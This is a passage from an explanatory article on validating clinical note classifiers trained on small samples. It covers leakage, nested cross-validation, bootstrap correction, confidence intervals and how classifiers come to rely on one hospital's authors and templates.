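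Learning speed differed a lot between diagnoses, so the researchers examined whether vocabulary could explain the difference. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and called a word "strong" if the absolute value of its weight exceeded 0.1 and "noisy" otherwise. At 10,000 notes, every 100 additional strong words were associated with about 0.04 higher accuracy, and every 100 additional noisy words with about 0.02 lower accuracy. In the diabetes task, a classifier trained on 1,000 notes already relied mainly on "diabetes", "metformin" and "dm", but it also gave weight to "with", "and" and "hospital". The larger training set mostly helped to filter out such words.

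The vocabulary result rests on nine data points, because the researchers excluded hypertension as an outlier. It is a plausible explanation for why some tasks need more notes, but it cannot yet be used to calculate how many.

All of the notes came from one Boston hospital, and the researchers did not test any classifier elsewhere, so the results do not show how many notes a classifier needs to work at a second hospital. The labels were billing codes, and coders can omit a condition that the note mentions, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Six hundred notes is therefore a rough minimum for a common diagnosis at one hospital, with a pretrained language model supplying the features.

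### Learning curves

A developer can run the same experiment on a smaller scale to produce a learning curve, which plots the score on unseen notes against the number of training notes. Adding the training score to the plot shows the small-sample gap, which is the distance between the two lines.

If the training and test scores are far apart and the test score is still rising, more notes should help. If the two scores have met at a disappointing level, more notes of the same kind won't help, and the developer needs better features or cleaner labels. The two text models in *FakeSpotter* (2026), a detector of online misinformation, show both patterns. For short texts, the gap between training and cross-validated ROC AUC narrowed to about 0.02, and the cross-validated score levelled off around 0.92. For long texts, a gap of about 0.04 remained at every size (0.88 in training, 0.84 in cross-validation),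 and the cross-validated score was still rising slowly at the largest size.

Learning curves are regular enough for forecasting. Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy}(n) = 1 - a - b\,n^{c}$$

where n is the number of training examples, a is the error that remains however many there are, b is a scale factor and c is a negative number that sets how quickly the curve flattens. If a is 0.10, b is 1 and c is −0.5, accuracy is 0.80 with 100 notes, 0.85 with 400 and 0.875 with 1,600. Each fourfold increase in labelling halves what is left to gain, and the ceiling is 0.90. On sentences about smoking from discharge summaries and on a non-clinical dataset, between 80 and 560 labelled examples were enough to predict later accuracy to within 0.01. More recently, *How many samples to label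 for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) applied a curve of the same form to chest X-rays, and its slope at about 50 labelled images correlated strongly with the final plateau.

Forecasts from very small samples need care because each point is noisy. In *Prompting is not enough*, Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 21 recordings of 19 patients to train a classifier that marks twelve kinds of shared decision-making in transcripts of conversations between surgeons and the families of children with scoliosis. With 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 patients, the average agreement with human coders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.11, 0.20, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.21. Anyone who had stopped at 12 patients would have seen the score falling. Modenesi and colleagues averaged only three random draws at each size, which is too few to smooth out such variation, and they draw no conclusion about the curve's shape.

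### Cross-validation and the best of ten settings

A developer with 300 labelled notes can hardly spare 100 for a test. K-fold cross-validation removes the need for a separate test set by splitting the notes into k parts, or folds, and testing on each in turn after training on the others. Developers usually choose five or ten folds. The average score is a fair estimate as long as the developer makes no choices based on it.

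Developers choose among many settings, such as the strength of a penalty, the number of words to keep or the type of model, and picking the one that scores best tends to inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose ten settings are all truly 80% accurate. With 200 notes, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 84% on average by luck. The errors are correlated because all ten settings are tested on the same notes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

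In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found that picking the best of ten models by their test scores raised ROC AUC by 0.04 on average across 2,047 public tabular datasets. On samples of 200 rows, the gain was about 0.07, and nearly all of it was luck. Roth does not settle how far these figures apply to text. Word features are more numerous and rarer than the columns of a typical table, so there is little reason to expect a smaller effect in text.

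Nested cross-validation removes the inflation by keeping the notes that guide the choices apart from the notes that produce the score:

1. Divide the notes into five outer parts and set the first aside.
2. Divide the remaining notes into five inner parts. Run ordinary cross-validation on them for every setting under consideration.
3. Take the setting with the best inner score and retrain with it on all the notes outside the first outer part.
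4. Test that classifier once on the first outer part and record the score.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other four outer parts, starting the choice of settings afresh each time.
6. Average the five scores.

With 20 settings, the procedure takes 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 inner training runs and five final ones. This requires little compute for logistic regression but a lot for a fine-tuned language model, which may explain why people skip it.

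The five outer rounds may choose five different settings, and students often ask Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, 2023) which one is "the model". None of them is, because the average score measures the whole procedure, including how it chooses settings. To get a classifier for use, the developer applies the procedure once more to all the notes. If the five choices differ widely, there are too few notes to choose a setting reliably.

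### Choosing words inside the fold

Every step that uses the labels needs the same separation, and in text classification the riskiest step is usually choosing the words. If a developer ranks all 10,000 terms by how well they separate positive from negative notes, keeps the best 500 and then cross-validates, each test part has already helped to choose the words. The four chance words from the example would be among those 500 and would appear predictive in every round.

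Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, illustrate how selecting features before splitting the data can inflate accuracy. They used 60 cases with random labels and 10,000 features of pure noise, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 93.3% when they selected features before splitting and 51.7% when they repeated the selection inside each fold.

*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) uses simulation to separate the effect of feature selection from that of tuning. The researchers generated random data with 50 features, then selected features and tuned the classifier on all the data before running ten-fold cross-validation. The score was above chance (50%) even with 1,000 cases, whereas nested cross-validation stayed at chance at every sample size. Moving only feature selection inside the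 folds removed most of the inflation, but moving only the tuning inside did not eliminate it. They also reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism and found that smaller studies reported higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between the logarithm of sample size and reported accuracy. Publication bias could produce some of that, but leaky validation would too.

Steps that don't use the labels matter much less. Calculating TF-IDF weights on all the notes before splitting breaks the rule, because the test notes affect the document counts. But in Roth's experiments, the comparable mistake of rescaling columns on the full dataset changed ROC AUC by less than 0.005. Fitting such steps inside the fold takes almost no extra work, so there is no reason not to, but a reader who finds this flaw in a published study needn't discard the result.

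When positives are rare, developers often oversample, repeating positive notes to balance the classes. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same note can end up on both sides of the split, and a classifier that memorises notes will recognise them. Roth found that oversampling before splitting raised the measured ROC AUC by 0.18 on samples of 200 rows and by 0.07 on samples of 2,000. Altered or machine-written copies of a note cause the same problem.

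### One patient, one fold

A random split can put one note about a patient in the training set and another in the test set. Both notes will mention the same rare disease or the same daughter who interprets, and they will often have the same label. The classifier can then label the test note correctly by recognising the patient, which inflates the test score.

The best measurements of patient leakage come from medical imaging. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy at detecting Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease was 29% to 55% too high when slices of one person's brain scan appeared in both the training and test sets. Notes about one patient are less alike than neighbouring slices of one brain, so the effect in text is probably smaller, but it may not be negligible. *Leakage- and Label-Aware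 Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examines a set of chest X-rays in which every patient with several images had the same labels and record data on all of them, even when the images were years apart, so a model that memorised the record data could use it to predict the labels of a patient's other images.

The remedy is to assign whole patients to folds, in the inner loop as well as the outer one. Repeated notes also reduce the amount of independent evidence. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the effective sample size:

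$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here N is the number of notes, m is the average number per patient and ρ is the correlation between notes of the same patient. A thousand notes with five per patient and a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 333 independent notes. The problem was more severe in the transcripts of surgical consultations. One of the twelve behaviours, a family's confidence in managing the child's care, had 126 labelled segments, but they formed only ten continuous passages from six patients. No method could detect this behaviour reliably, although human coders agreed well on it.

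Large language models have added a new route for leaks. Modenesi and colleagues put four labelled examples into a language model's prompt, stored its answers and used them as inputs to a second classifier. They never took examples from the recording being processed, but two patients had two recordings each, and for 3 of the 21 recordings an example came from the same patient's other visit. Excluding the whole patient still left a leak. Labelled passages from three of the 19 patients had served as examples when the language model processed other patients, whose stored answers then trained the second classifier. When that classifier was tested on the three patients, their labels had already influenced its training data. Modenesi and colleagues couldn't say how much difference this made, and they left the affected results out of their main findings. They advise choosing the examples anew inside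 each outer fold.

### The bias of leaving one out

Developers with very few notes sometimes use leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they test on one note at a time and train on all the rest. With some scores, this method makes a classifier look worse than it is.

In leave-one-out cross-validation on the same 200 notes, 20 of them positive, the training set is 9.5% positive (19 of 199) when the held-out note is positive and 10.1% positive (20 of 199) when it is negative. A heavily penalised model predicts close to the average of its training labels, so it gives every positive note a slightly lower score than every negative one. The ROC AUC of the 200 pooled predictions is then 0, instead of the 0.5 expected from an uninformative model.

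*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) showed this bias on random data, where logistic regression had an average ROC AUC of 0.23. The bias does more harm when developers use leave-one-out to choose settings. It lowers the scores of strongly penalised models most, so the procedure favours weak penalties, which allow overfitting. In data on side effects of cancer immunotherapy, leave-one-out picked a much weaker penalty than a corrected version did.

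The correction is to remove one randomly chosen case with the opposite label from each training set, so that the share of positives never changes. Folds that all contain the same share of positives also work. For example, 200 notes with 20 positives could be split into ten folds, each with two positives and 18 negatives. Leave-one-out remains sound for accuracy, as Sasse and colleagues point out, because each note is counted as right or wrong by itself, without ranking predictions from different models.

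### Bootstrap correction and the calibration slope

Medical statisticians more often estimate overfitting with the bootstrap, which uses all the notes for training and then subtracts an estimate of the flattery. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, set out the usual method, which goes back to the statistician Frank Harrell. The developer trains on all N notes and records the training score, A. Then comes a bootstrap sample, meaning N notes drawn at random from the same N with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. The developer repeats the entire recipe on this sample and scores the new classifier twice, once on the sample itself and once on the original notes. The difference is the optimism. After several hundred samples,

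$$\text{corrected score} = A - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(A_b - T_b\right)$$

where B is the number of samples, A_b is the score of the b-th classifier on its own sample and T_b is its score on the original notes. In a model of complications after brain surgery, *Which Clinical, Radiological, Inflammatory, and Lesion-Related Characteristics*, the ROC AUC was 0.793 on the training data and the average optimism over 1,000 samples was 0.017, which left 0.777 after rounding.

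Bootstrap optimism correction works well for a regression with a handful of predictors, but it can fail badly for text. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original notes, so scoring the classifier on the original notes isn't a test on unseen notes. *Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* (2024) describes the resulting bias as slight, but it can be large for a classifier that memorises its training notes. If such a classifier guesses on all other notes, and half of the notes are positive, it scores 100% on each bootstrap sample and 81.6% on the original notes (the 63.2% it has seen plus half of the rest). Subtracting the 18.4-point difference from its 100% training accuracy gives a corrected accuracy of 81.6%, although the true figure is 50%. Fine-tuned language models can come close to memorising a few hundred notes, so nested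 cross-validation is safer for them, as is a bootstrap that scores each classifier only on the notes its sample left out.

The bootstrap can also estimate the calibration slope, which can't be measured directly on the training notes. For logistic regression without a penalty, the slope on the training data is always exactly 1, however badly the model overfits. In *Development and internal validation of a risk prediction model*, a model of arm swelling after breast cancer surgery had a slope of 1.000 on its training data and 0.711 after correction, so its predicted risks were too extreme even though it still ranked patients well.

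Small samples also make the calibration slope very uncertain. The brain surgery model's corrected slope was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with severe overfitting and with none. Such intervals may even be too narrow. Takano and colleagues show that two established bootstrap intervals are suited to how well classifiers built the same way do on average, rather than how well one particular classifier will do on new patients. For the calibration slope, one of these intervals contains the particular classifier's true value far less often than it should.

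### Predictions that change with the sample

Predictions for individual patients can be unstable even when the average score is steady. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) explains that another sample of the same size from the same population could have produced a substantially different model. Retraining on 100 or more bootstrap samples and listing the predictions for each note shows how much they vary. If a note has a predicted risk of 0.35 and the retrained classifiers' predictions range from 0.05 to 0.80, its label at a threshold of 0.32 depends on which notes happened to be in the training set.

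A developer should also retrain the model on the same data with different random seeds, because neural networks start from random values. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compares the variation caused by changing the seed with the variation caused by changing the training data, across 100 retrainings with 500 and with 5,000 training cases. Choosing the seed with the best test score tends to overstate how well the model will perform on new notes.

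Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, keeps only features that a model selects in at least 70% of bootstrap runs. This removes features that depend on one or two cases, but when the features are words, it doesn't reliably remove those that match the label by chance. A word that occurs in three positive notes and no others will appear in about 95% of bootstrap samples, and always only in positive notes, because the samples are drawn from the same 200 notes. Barnard therefore runs the selection inside each outer fold of a nested cross-validation, so that testing on notes not used for selection can reveal the error.

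### Shuffling the labels

A developer can test nearly the whole procedure at once by shuffling the labels at random among the notes, rerunning everything from word selection to the final score, and repeating this many times. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the text, ROC AUC should average 0.5, and PR AUC should be near the share of positives. If the scores stay clearly higher, test labels are leaking into training somewhere.

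A random-label test can detect patients who appear on both sides of a split only if the developer shuffles labels between patients, so that all of one patient's notes get the same random label. If one patient's notes get different labels, recognising the patient doesn't help the classifier, and the leak goes undetected. In *AI slipping on tiles* (2019), classifiers trained on small image tiles cut from pathology slides scored above chance on random labels when tiles from one patient were on both sides of the split, but only at chance when the researchers split by patient.

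The shuffled-label check cannot detect notes that reveal the label. If a nurse adds "referred to psychiatry for self-harm" after the decision the classifier is meant to support, shuffling breaks the link between that phrase and the label, as it does for every other phrase. Finding the leak requires reading the notes and the highest-weighted words. The developers of the classifier with 10,627 features masked such phrases before training.

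### How wide the error is

A perfectly clean test can still be too small to say much. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test notes correctly, its accuracy is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The calculation is Wilson's formula for a proportion:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with p̂ = 0.9, n = 100 and z = 1.96. A rival that gets 86 right is not demonstrably worse.

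For recall, n is the number of positive notes, which is much smaller than the total. A classifier that finds 16 of 20 positives has a recall of 80%, with an interval from 58% to 92%. Estimating a recall of 80% to within five points either way takes about 250 positive notes. If 1.5% of notes are positive, that means labelling more than 16,000 random notes, which would take 330 hours at the Melbourne team's rate.

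Cross-validation makes the most of a small set by using every note as a test note, but the usual way of calculating a confidence interval for its score is wrong. Many researchers take the standard deviation of the scores from five folds, divide by the square root of five and multiply by 1.96. The division assumes that the five scores are independent, which they aren't, because any two of the classifiers share most of their training notes. In Roth's datasets, these "95%" intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time, compared with about 87% without the division. When patients have several notes, it is better to resample whole patients, recalculate the score each time and take the middle 95% of the results, as Modenesi and colleagues did. Their best classifier had a kappa of 0.24, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.28. They acknowledge that this interval is somewhat too narrow because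 they had developed their settings on the same recordings.

### What the development hospital's notes cannot reveal

All of these checks reuse notes from one hospital, so they can't detect a cue that holds throughout that hospital, like the pasted line about a safety plan. Keeping each patient's notes together doesn't help, because the line appears in the notes of many patients. Every bootstrap sample contains it, and the calibration slope can still be exactly 1. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the template as well as to the injuries, so the score falls to chance as it should.

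Collecting more notes from the same hospital doesn't help either, and it can make the classifier depend more on the template. A classifier trained with 20 positive notes may not have enough evidence to put much weight on the template, but one trained with 2,000 will. The Melbourne developers had thousands of positive notes, and their classifier still lost accuracy at Latrobe.

Pooling notes from several hospitals and splitting them at random has the same weakness, because each hospital's habits then appear in both the training and test sets. Baygin and colleagues recommend leaving out one whole centre at a time if the classifier is meant for new centres. They add that three centres allow only three such trials, which can't show how the classifier would do across hospitals in general. A developer with notes from only one hospital can't do this, and the nearest substitute is to hold out a department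 or a group of authors.

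## How a classifier comes to depend on one hospital's habits of writing

Hospitals assign patients to clinicians partly by condition. A patient who has taken an overdose sees the mental health nurse, and a patient with an irregular heartbeat sees a cardiologist. Each clinician has their own way of writing, and many start from a template. The style of a note therefore predicts the diagnosis, and a classifier trained on the notes can use that style to classify them.

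Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, set this out as a causal model with four parts: the patient's condition, the author, the clinical facts and the note. The condition influences both who writes the note and which facts there are to record. The author and the facts together determine the text. The probability of any combination is then a product:

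$$P(\text{condition}) \times P(\text{author} \mid \text{condition}) \times P(\text{facts} \mid \text{condition}) \times P(\text{note} \mid \text{facts}, \text{author})$$

A patient's condition affects the text of a note in two ways. It affects which facts are recorded, such as twenty swallowed tablets, and who writes the note, which brings in habits such as the mental health nurse's standard opening line. A classifier receives only the text and can use either kind of evidence. Here, a spurious correlation is a link between author and condition that may change at another hospital. In the formula, the second factor can take any value while the other three stay fixed.

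If a classifier could recover the facts from a note perfectly, knowing who wrote the note would add nothing. Feder and colleagues prove that a classifier using only the facts has the lowest worst-case error over all possible ways of assigning patients to authors. But real classifiers recover the facts imperfectly. The Melbourne classifier missed the overdose in "taken aloe pain killers", and for a note like that it would help to know that the mental health nurse wrote it. Relying on style can therefore raise accuracy at the development hospital, so training reinforces it.

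### Why more notes from the same hospital do not help

Suppose 150 of a hospital's 10,000 triage notes describe self-harm. One mental health nurse wrote 120 of those 150 notes and 480 of the others, and opened every one with "Thank you for involving us", a phrase nobody else used.

| | Self-harm | Not self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Note opens with the phrase | 120 | 480 |
| Note does not | 30 | 9,370 |

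The odds of self-harm are 0.25 with the phrase and 0.0032 without it, a ratio of 78. If the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the text once the label is known, unpenalized logistic regression gives it a weight of about log 78, or 4.4.

At a receiving hospital where every nurse uses the phrase, it raises the score of a note about a sprained ankle from 0.01 to 0.44, above the Melbourne threshold of 0.32. At a hospital where nobody uses it, a self-harm note that would have scored 0.90 with the phrase scores 0.10.

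With 100,000 notes from the development hospital, all four counts would be about ten times as large and the ratio would still be 78. The weight's standard error would shrink from about 0.21 to 0.07, giving a more precise estimate of a value that holds only at that hospital. By contrast, words that match the label by chance lose their apparent link to it as notes accumulate.

Notes in which the link does not hold, such as self-harm notes by many other nurses, would help. Feder and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect a dataset large enough to avoid such associations, partly because some conditions are rare and privacy limits what hospitals can share.

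### Different patients and different words

The other causes of a transfer gap correspond to other factors in the formula. If self-harm is more common at the receiving hospital, the first factor has changed. If a larger share of self-harm cases are overdoses, the third factor has changed. If staff write "panadol" instead of "paracetamol", the facts are the same but the last factor has changed.

Differences in wording can greatly reduce a classifier's performance even without any spurious cue. In *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, a model for detecting abbreviations had an F-score of 0.95 on cardiology notes and 0.85 on general medicine notes, probably because the general medicine notes contained abbreviations and contexts it had not been trained on. *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset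 Distance* (Khambete, Su and colleagues, 2020) mentions a rule-based negation detector that misses "afebrile" (without fever), a word that is less common in some hospital systems than in others.

Unfamiliar words mostly cause missed cases, since the classifier has no weight for them. A spurious cue, such as the nurse's phrase, causes both missed cases and false positives. The two problems also need different remedies, since a list of local drug names would let the classifier recognize "panadol" but would not stop it from relying on the phrase.

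In real notes the causes are mixed, so the Melbourne researchers could not fully separate the effect of more overdoses from that of different wording. The causal model is also idealised, because it changes who sees which patients but keeps the same authors, whereas a receiving hospital has clinicians whose writing styles are absent from the classifier's training data.

### Template words in operative notes

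Templates give classifiers plenty of non-clinical text to learn from. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 inpatient progress notes in which only 18% of the text was written by the note's author, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates.

Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, found signs that their classifier was using stock sentences. They trained random forests on 630 operative notes about 311 children at one academic medical centre. The main classifier, which identified the type of operation, had a ROC AUC of 0.93. Its highly weighted terms included "wish proceed" and "take operative". The program had dropped words like "to" and reduced verbs to their base forms, so these terms probably came from stock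 sentences about a family wishing to proceed and a patient being taken to the operating room, which don't describe surgical technique.

Such phrases could still predict the type of operation. Of the 958 procedures in the notes, 581 were in an "other" class that included ear tubes, eye surgery and spinal fusions. Surgeons from other specialties would normally perform these operations, so a phrase from the cleft surgeons' template would help to separate their notes from the rest. This explanation is a guess, but it corresponds to the path through the author in the causal model.

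Cox and colleagues point out that several surgeons wrote the notes and that the templates changed between 2016 and 2024, which should weaken the classifier's dependence on the hospital's writing habits without removing it. When they tested the main classifier, they kept each patient's notes in one fold, but a surgeon's notes could still be in both training and test folds. They had too few cases to keep each patient's notes together for finer distinctions. A classifier that separated first cleft lip repairs from revisions had a ROC AUC of 1.0 with only nine real revisions, and they warn that this may be too high because notes by the same surgeon or about the same patient could appear in both the training and test data.

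A large weight on a template word suggests that a classifier may lose accuracy at other hospitals, but does not prove that it will. The heart-surgery classifier that Lee and colleagues built also read operative notes, and its accuracy held up at two satellite hospitals. The size of any drop depends on how clinicians at the new hospital write their notes.

### Drug use inferred from drinking and smoking

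Language models can also rely on the wrong text without any training on the hospital's notes. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, had several models classify patients' drug use as current, past, or none/unknown from the social-history sections of intensive-care notes from Boston. The models first located the words about drug use and then answered a multiple-choice question about its timing.

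The researchers counted false positives, meaning notes with no recorded drug use that a model labelled as current or past use. They compared notes that recorded current or past drinking with notes that did not, and did the same for smoking.

| Model and method | Drinking recorded | No drinking recorded | Smoking recorded | No smoking recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, instructions only | 66% | 29% | 61% | 30% |
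| Llama 70B, three worked examples | 48% | 12% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama 70B, up to eight examples | 46% | 11% | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 70B, warning not to assume | 41% | 5% | 30% | 11% |
| Llama 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 34% | 7% | 26% | 11% |
| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 73% | 37% | 74% | 34% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on Boston notes | 32% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Med42 70B (a medical model), three examples | 67% | 16% | 57% | 20% |
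| Qwen 72B, three examples | 63% | 47% | 53% | 53% |

To check whether mentions of alcohol caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted them and ran the models again. Llama 70B's false-positive rate on drinkers' notes fell from 66% to 55%. The rate on notes with no recorded drinking was 29%, so the deleted words explain only about 11 of the 37 points between the two groups. Drinkers' notes presumably differ in other ways too, and many still mention smoking.

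All the mitigations reduced false positives, and for Llama 70B step-by-step reasoning reduced them most. But the rate halved for drinkers and fell to a quarter of its earlier level for non-drinkers, so drinkers went from being 2.3 times as likely as non-drinkers to get a false label to being five times as likely. The fine-tuned model also improved a lot, but the researchers trained and tested it on notes from the same hospital, so it may also have learned that hospital's writing habits.

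Men had a higher false positive rate than women. With instructions only, it was 71% among male drinkers and 54% among female drinkers. Those percentages correspond to 74 of 104 men and 22 of 41 women, groups small enough that chance could account for part of the difference.

Sakib and colleagues attribute this shortcut to associations from the models' general training, so it is not strictly hospital-specific and would probably cause errors at any hospital. The number of errors depends on how often drinking and drug use go together in the local patients, which varies between hospitals. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones may rely less on such cues.

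### Holding out authors, wards and specialties

A developer with only one hospital's notes can imitate a move to another hospital by holding out whole groups of notes. The developer puts all notes from one author, ward, specialty or year in the same fold, rather than splitting notes at random. A cue that only the training authors use can't help the classifier on the held-out authors' notes, so a grouped score well below the random-split score suggests that the classifier depends on such cues.

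The comparison can mislead when the groups differ in size or mix. In the example of the mental health nurse, holding out that nurse's notes leaves only 30 positive notes for training, which alone would lower the score. A fairer comparison is with a classifier trained on randomly chosen notes, with as many positives and as many negatives as remain after the nurse's notes are held out.

In a systematic test of this kind, Khambete and colleagues took 2,955 sentences containing a disease name from the oncology, cardiology and pulmonology records in MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care dataset. They marked whether the patient had the disease ("yes", "no" or "maybe"). They then built seven training sets of similar size, one for each specialty and each combination of specialties. They fine-tuned SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers, on each training set and tested every classifier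 on seven matching test sets.

The classifiers trained on one specialty had a mean ROC AUC of 0.92 on that specialty, 0.87 on test sets that mixed it with others and 0.83 on test sets without it. Averaging the three labels for each pair of single specialties gives a more detailed picture:

| Trained on | Tested on oncology | Tested on cardiology | Tested on pulmonology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
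| Cardiology | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Pulmonology | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The benchmark in each column is the classifier trained on that specialty. Nearly all of the loss is in the oncology column, where classifiers trained on other specialties scored about 0.2 below the oncology classifier. On cardiology sentences, the oncology classifier did slightly better than the cardiology one. All of the oncology test sentences came from discharge summaries, compared with only 30 of the 902 cardiology sentences. Much of the apparent loss between specialties could therefore be due to differences in note type, as Khambete and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier trained on all three specialties matched or beat the single-specialty classifiers with no more than about 700 training sentences, so more varied training data helped even without an increase in quantity.

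Grouped splits cannot detect a cue that every group shares. A classifier can also score well on these splits and later lose accuracy. For example, the Melbourne classifier kept its score on notes from four later years but then lost accuracy at Latrobe.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of notes

Khambete and colleagues also asked whether a developer could predict the loss without any labels. They converted each sentence into a list of 768 numbers with SciBERT and measured the cosine distance between two sentences a and b:

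$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The distance between a training set and a test set is the median of d over all pairs of one training sentence and one test sentence. It averaged 0.230 when the two sets covered the same specialties and 0.245 when they had none in common. An increase of 0.01 in this distance was associated with a ROC AUC about 0.05 lower for "yes" and 0.08 lower for "no", but with no change for "maybe".

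This distance takes little compute, and a hospital could calculate it from unlabelled notes before adopting a classifier. But it is a weak predictor. It explained 35% of the variation in ROC AUC for "yes" and 30% for "no", and the 49 pairs used to calculate those figures reuse the same few training and test sets. The median can also hide a large difference. Khambete and colleagues give the example that if 51% of sentence pairs in two sets were identical and 49% were opposite, the distance would be 0.

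A more basic problem is that the distance ignores labels. If a hospital moves the mental health nurse to the chest pain clinic and another nurse takes over the self-harm patients, the overall mix of styles and illnesses stays almost the same, so the distance barely changes. But a classifier that treats the first nurse's opening phrase as a sign of self-harm will now pick out chest pain patients.

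### Recognising the author from the text

If a model can't tell who wrote a note, a classifier can hardly be using the author's style. A proper test has to separate style from subject matter, because a model could recognise a cardiologist's notes from the heart conditions they mention alone.

Zhao, Alili and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style*, controlled for subject matter by having ten clinicians each summarise the same 30 patients' charts. A large language model judged whether pairs of summaries had the same author. Without examples, its accuracy ranged from 45% to 62% over six trials. Always answering "different" would have scored 67%, since two thirds of the pairs had different authors. With 100 labelled pairs and a prompt about rhythm, narration and sentence structure, accuracy reached 73% on a test set in which half the pairs had the same author. Two less specific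 prompts scored 46% and 47%, so the 73% probably depends partly on the choice of prompt.

Of the word- and character-level similarity scores tested, only Jaro–Winkler was reliably higher between one clinician's summaries of different patients than between different clinicians' summaries of the same patient. Jaro–Winkler gives extra weight to matching opening characters, so the difference may reflect how each clinician begins a summary.

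Recognising who wrote a dictated or free-form summary is much harder than recognising a department's template. But a recognisable author is a problem only if the classifier's predictions depend on that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of imaging models, distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it: a model's internal representation may reveal which hospital an image came from even though its predictions don't use that information. The same holds for models that classify notes.

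### Auditing attributes with G-AUDIT

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a procedure that scores every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's sex or the clinical specialty, on recognisability and a second measure before anyone trains a classifier.

Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between attribute A and label Y:

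$$\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example of the mental health nurse, knowing whether the nurse wrote the note reduces uncertainty about the label from 0.112 bits to 0.073 bits, or by about 35%. G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for chance agreement and the number of categories.

Detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the text. G-AUDIT measures it by training a model to predict the attribute and calculating the mutual information between the predicted and true values on held-out notes. When the condition shapes the text, as in diagnosis, G-AUDIT trains a separate model for each label, because a single model might identify the nurse just by recognising self-harm.

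An attribute of a note, such as who wrote it, is a likely shortcut if the text makes it easy to identify and it strongly predicts the label. A nurse with a distinctive style poses little risk if their mix of patients is ordinary, because knowing who wrote the note doesn't help predict the label. A specialist with an unusual mix of patients also poses little risk if their notes look like everyone else's, because the classifier can't tell who wrote them.

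Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to 5,201 short passages from Johns Hopkins records, which annotators had labelled for stigmatising language about patients. Specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of the three tasks, the one on compliance and the one on appearance or demeanour. In those tasks, a classifier is therefore more likely to learn which department wrote the passage than to pick up race or sex directly. It could still be unfair, because department partly indicates sex and race. The obstetrics patients were all female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

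To estimate the possible damage, G-AUDIT inserts an artificial marker, such as one extra token, whose correlation with the label is chosen in advance. It then trains a classifier and tests it on data in which the correlation is reversed. On skin images and tables of intensive-care data, a marker as informative as the riskiest real attributes lowered ROC AUC by around 0.2. This is a worst case, since the correlation will rarely be completely reversed at a receiving hospital.

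The audit covers only the attributes that someone recorded. Template use is often missing from research data, though the databases of Epic, a widely used record system, store which templates and earlier notes went into each note. Cahoon and colleagues had this information at Stanford but not for MIMIC-III. The audit also can't show whether an attribute is a legitimate clue. Age, for example, may have high utility and high detectability because it affects the disease, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge each flagged attribute.

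### Reading the weights and editing the notes

Feature attribution estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, and it works directly on the finished classifier. For a linear model, a word's contribution is its weight times its TF-IDF value. Cox and colleagues noticed "wish proceed" by looking through the top terms, which takes little time. Attribution works less well when the cue is a rhythm or layout whose effect is spread over many small weights, or when a template phrase looks clinical. For example, "denies suicidal ideation" could be a nurse's finding or a default line in a form.

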